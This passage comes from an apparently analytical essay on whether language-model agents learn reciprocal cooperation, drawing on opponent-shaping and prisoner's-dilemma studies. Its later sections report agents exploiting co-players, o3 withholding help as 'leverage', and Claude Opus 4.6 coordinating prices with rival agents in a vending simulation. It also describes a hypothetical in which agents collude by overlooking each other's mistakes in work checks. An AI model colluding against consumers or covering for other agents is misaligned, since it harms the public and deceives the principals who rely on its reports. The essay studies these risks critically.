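The best reason to take shaping results seriously is that they don't rely on goodwill. A company may not want a negotiating agent that cares about the other side's profits, and the last row of the table shows why. Agents trained on the combined score averaged an almost perfect 49.9 points with each other, but greedy agents playing against them scored nearly three times as much as they did. A reciprocal agent gives up much less to a greedy one, so a company could deploy it without expecting goodwill from every rival, and competition wouldn't necessarily drive such agents out.

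Self-interest can also lead an agent to exploit its co-player. ShapeLLM's agent was maximising its own reward when it reduced its co-player's reward to 0.10. Whether a self-interested shaper cooperates depends on whether its co-player can make exploitation unprofitable, which the naive learner in ShapeLLM could not do.

Another reason is that COALA-PG and in-context inference both produced reciprocal cooperation without white-box access. If cooperation had appeared only when agents could differentiate through each other's learning, it would have little relevance to companies that hide their weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* suggests that standard training might be enough to produce cooperation in large models, because their data is varied.

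Both methods replaced white-box access with a carefully chosen population of co-players, and small changes to that population brought back defection. A company's training data can be highly varied without containing many repeated games in which an agent does better by adapting to its co-player. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training created no pressure to adapt in this way. The two methods show that reciprocity is possible without white-box access, which raises the chance of seeing it among advanced agents, but how much depends on training data that outsiders can't inspect.

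### Objections and replies

Most of the cooperation came from agents that had trained together by the same method. Piche and colleagues paired trained agents by run, so each Advantage Alignment agent in the second row of the table played a partner from its own run. These partners may share habits that a stranger wouldn't recognise, such as a way of announcing their hands. But commercial agents may also be similar to one another, since nearly all of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues reviewed rely on three model families. And the agents that learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment policy hadn't trained by that method, although they had many games to adjust to it.

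Most of the experiments also used small policies, but this matters less than it might seem. Reciprocity is a simple strategy, and Advantage Alignment has now produced it in a 7-billion-parameter model that negotiates in ordinary language. GPT-OSS-120B's size didn't protect it from a model about a seventeenth as large, because the smaller model was learning and GPT-OSS-120B was fixed. The failure with Olmo is more worrying, since it suggests that a method tuned on one model may not work on another of the same size.

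The choice of games is a more serious problem. In all of these experiments, the same two players meet repeatedly and each learns exactly what the other did. Trust-and-Split also reveals the private hands after every round, so players soon discover any lie. A company's purchasing agent, by contrast, may never learn a supplier's costs and may not recognise the supplier's agent the next time they meet. Simplified games are still the right way to test a mechanism, because researchers can remove one component at a time. But they can't show how often advanced agents will meet under conditions where reciprocity works, and the forecast depends on that.

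ShapeLLM's result is consistent with the three-step account, even though it might look like direct evidence against reciprocity, because the account predicts that a shaper will exploit a naive learner and cooperate only with another shaper. But this supports a narrower forecast, in which advanced agents might reciprocate with their equals and exploit everyone else. A deployed model with fixed weights isn't the equal of a rival that can train against it for a few hundred dollars. Equals can also do badly, as LOLA agents did when they crashed in the game of chicken.

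The last objection is that language-model agents can read the rules, recognise a prisoner's dilemma and reason their way to a strategy without taking a gradient step. The in-context experiments partly answer this, because adaptation within a game played the same role in them as a naive learner's weight updates. If reasoning models adapt in the same way, the mechanism could apply to them. However, tests on models not known to have been trained for opponent shaping suggest that many don't adapt this way.

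### Reciprocity in models never trained to shape

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three reasoning models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Some scripts were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, and others were extortionate. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous players and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

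A player facing a fixed extorter usually earns the most by cooperating, but these models mostly refused to. In one explanation, Claude wrote that it would answer defection with defection to give the other player a reason to switch back. *SODE* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models ended up near mutual defection when they faced extortion. Models trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length, showed little sign of adapting to either kind of player.

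This affects the mechanism as well as the forecast. In the three-step account, agents first learn to extort co-players that give in. A shaping agent would have trouble learning this against a model that refuses, and might learn to offer fair terms instead, as extorters do against "unbending" strategies. That would still be reciprocity, but it wouldn't have come from mutual extortion. De Melo and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would happen, because its scripted players never learned.

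Earlier models had some of the same tendencies. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best-known strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and forgive, and they detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds.

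A rival explanation is that models learned about reciprocity from people. Their training text includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and all three models in de Melo and colleagues' study mentioned tit-for-tat when explaining their moves. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could then strengthen or weaken the tendency to reciprocate.

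Sometimes the cooperation depends mostly on how the actions are named. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds, with the models answering each round with only the name of an action. Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. This effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Llama-3-70B also defected almost constantly when it reasoned step by step before choosing.

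Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used random pairs of letters as labels and still found strong reciprocity in some of the 25 models tested, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The table shows how often three of these models cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, both overall and in the last of ten rounds, when the models knew that no retaliation could follow.

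| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini defected in the last round, as one would expect of an agent that cooperates only to protect future gains. Claude's behaviour suggests something more like a norm, although it may also have failed to think ahead. A co-player that saw only the first nine rounds would find the two almost identical. De Melo and colleagues also found that, with generous players, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected.

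One model in Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after its co-player defected (22.2% of the time) than after its co-player cooperated (14.3%), so a co-player could do well by defecting against it.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Claude played only against fixed strategies while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Comparisons within a product line are safer. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso found that which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, and attributed the differences mainly to training.

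*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of models from seven families of small open models: the original text predictor, a version trained on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200-round games against each other. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with the last 40 rounds visible, the text predictors cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with roughly 14% after training on examples and 10% after training on preferences or rewards.

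Post-training may not have destroyed cooperation, because the text predictors may not have been cooperating in any meaningful sense to begin with. They cooperated about 54% of the time whether the benefit to the others was 2.4 times the giver's cost or only 1.1 times, which is hard to distinguish from choosing almost at random between the two available actions. The post-trained models responded to the size of the payoffs and to what had happened earlier. Across six games, showing them 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after the first stage of post-training and 11 after the second, compared with an average of only about 1 point for the text predictors.

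*The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Playing a prisoner's dilemma without writing out its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% of the time when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both conditions. Constant cooperation like Gemma's can't show whether a model reciprocates, because reciprocators and unconditional cooperators act alike until somebody defects.

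Greater ability doesn't reliably make agents cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 deliberately withheld help from other agents even though it would have lost nothing by helping, and it described what it held back as "leverage".

In some studies the reciprocity comes from the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents bidding for a shared resource learned to keep their bids low and approached the best joint outcome. The researchers had told them that low bids would benefit everyone, and to match a low bid and punish a high one. Agents told only to maximise their earnings over the whole game changed their actions slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves. An owner can evidently get reciprocity by asking for it in plain language, without any shaping, at least in simple games.

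These studies are more direct evidence about future agents than the shaping experiments are, because they test the kind of model that companies deploy. They show that some language models already reciprocate and that others, including newer ones from the same developer, don't. Reciprocity in advanced agents wouldn't by itself confirm the shaping account, since human text and post-training could also produce it. To separate the explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without co-players that adapt, then test them in unfamiliar games with neutral labels. The difference between the two groups should be large if the shaping account is right and small if reciprocity comes mainly from human text.

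### When cooperation is collusion

A prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out the customers who pay more when two shops cooperate by keeping prices high. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. It cites a February 2026 report from Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. In that simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked".

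Sellers can also collude without communicating. Each keeps its price high because it expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own, as in tit-for-tat. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such reward-and-punishment strategies a classic explanation of tacit collusion, and discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents charged more than competitive prices. A training method that makes agents better at reciprocity could therefore make them better at tacit collusion.

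Differences between agents can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar agents that valued future profits highly kept prices above the competitive level, but some differences between the agents brought prices down. A difference in model size alone did not lower prices, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. If agents from the same few model families do cooperate more easily because they are similar, that similarity may also help them collude.

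Cooperation between agents could also harm their own principals. Suppose two companies' agents check each other's work, and each overlooks the other's mistakes as long as the other does the same. Both agents get good reports while their companies get bad work. An experimenter who counted only cooperative moves would record this as successful reciprocity. To detect the problem, the experimenter would have to measure what the companies received. Most shaping experiments can't do this because their games contain no principals.
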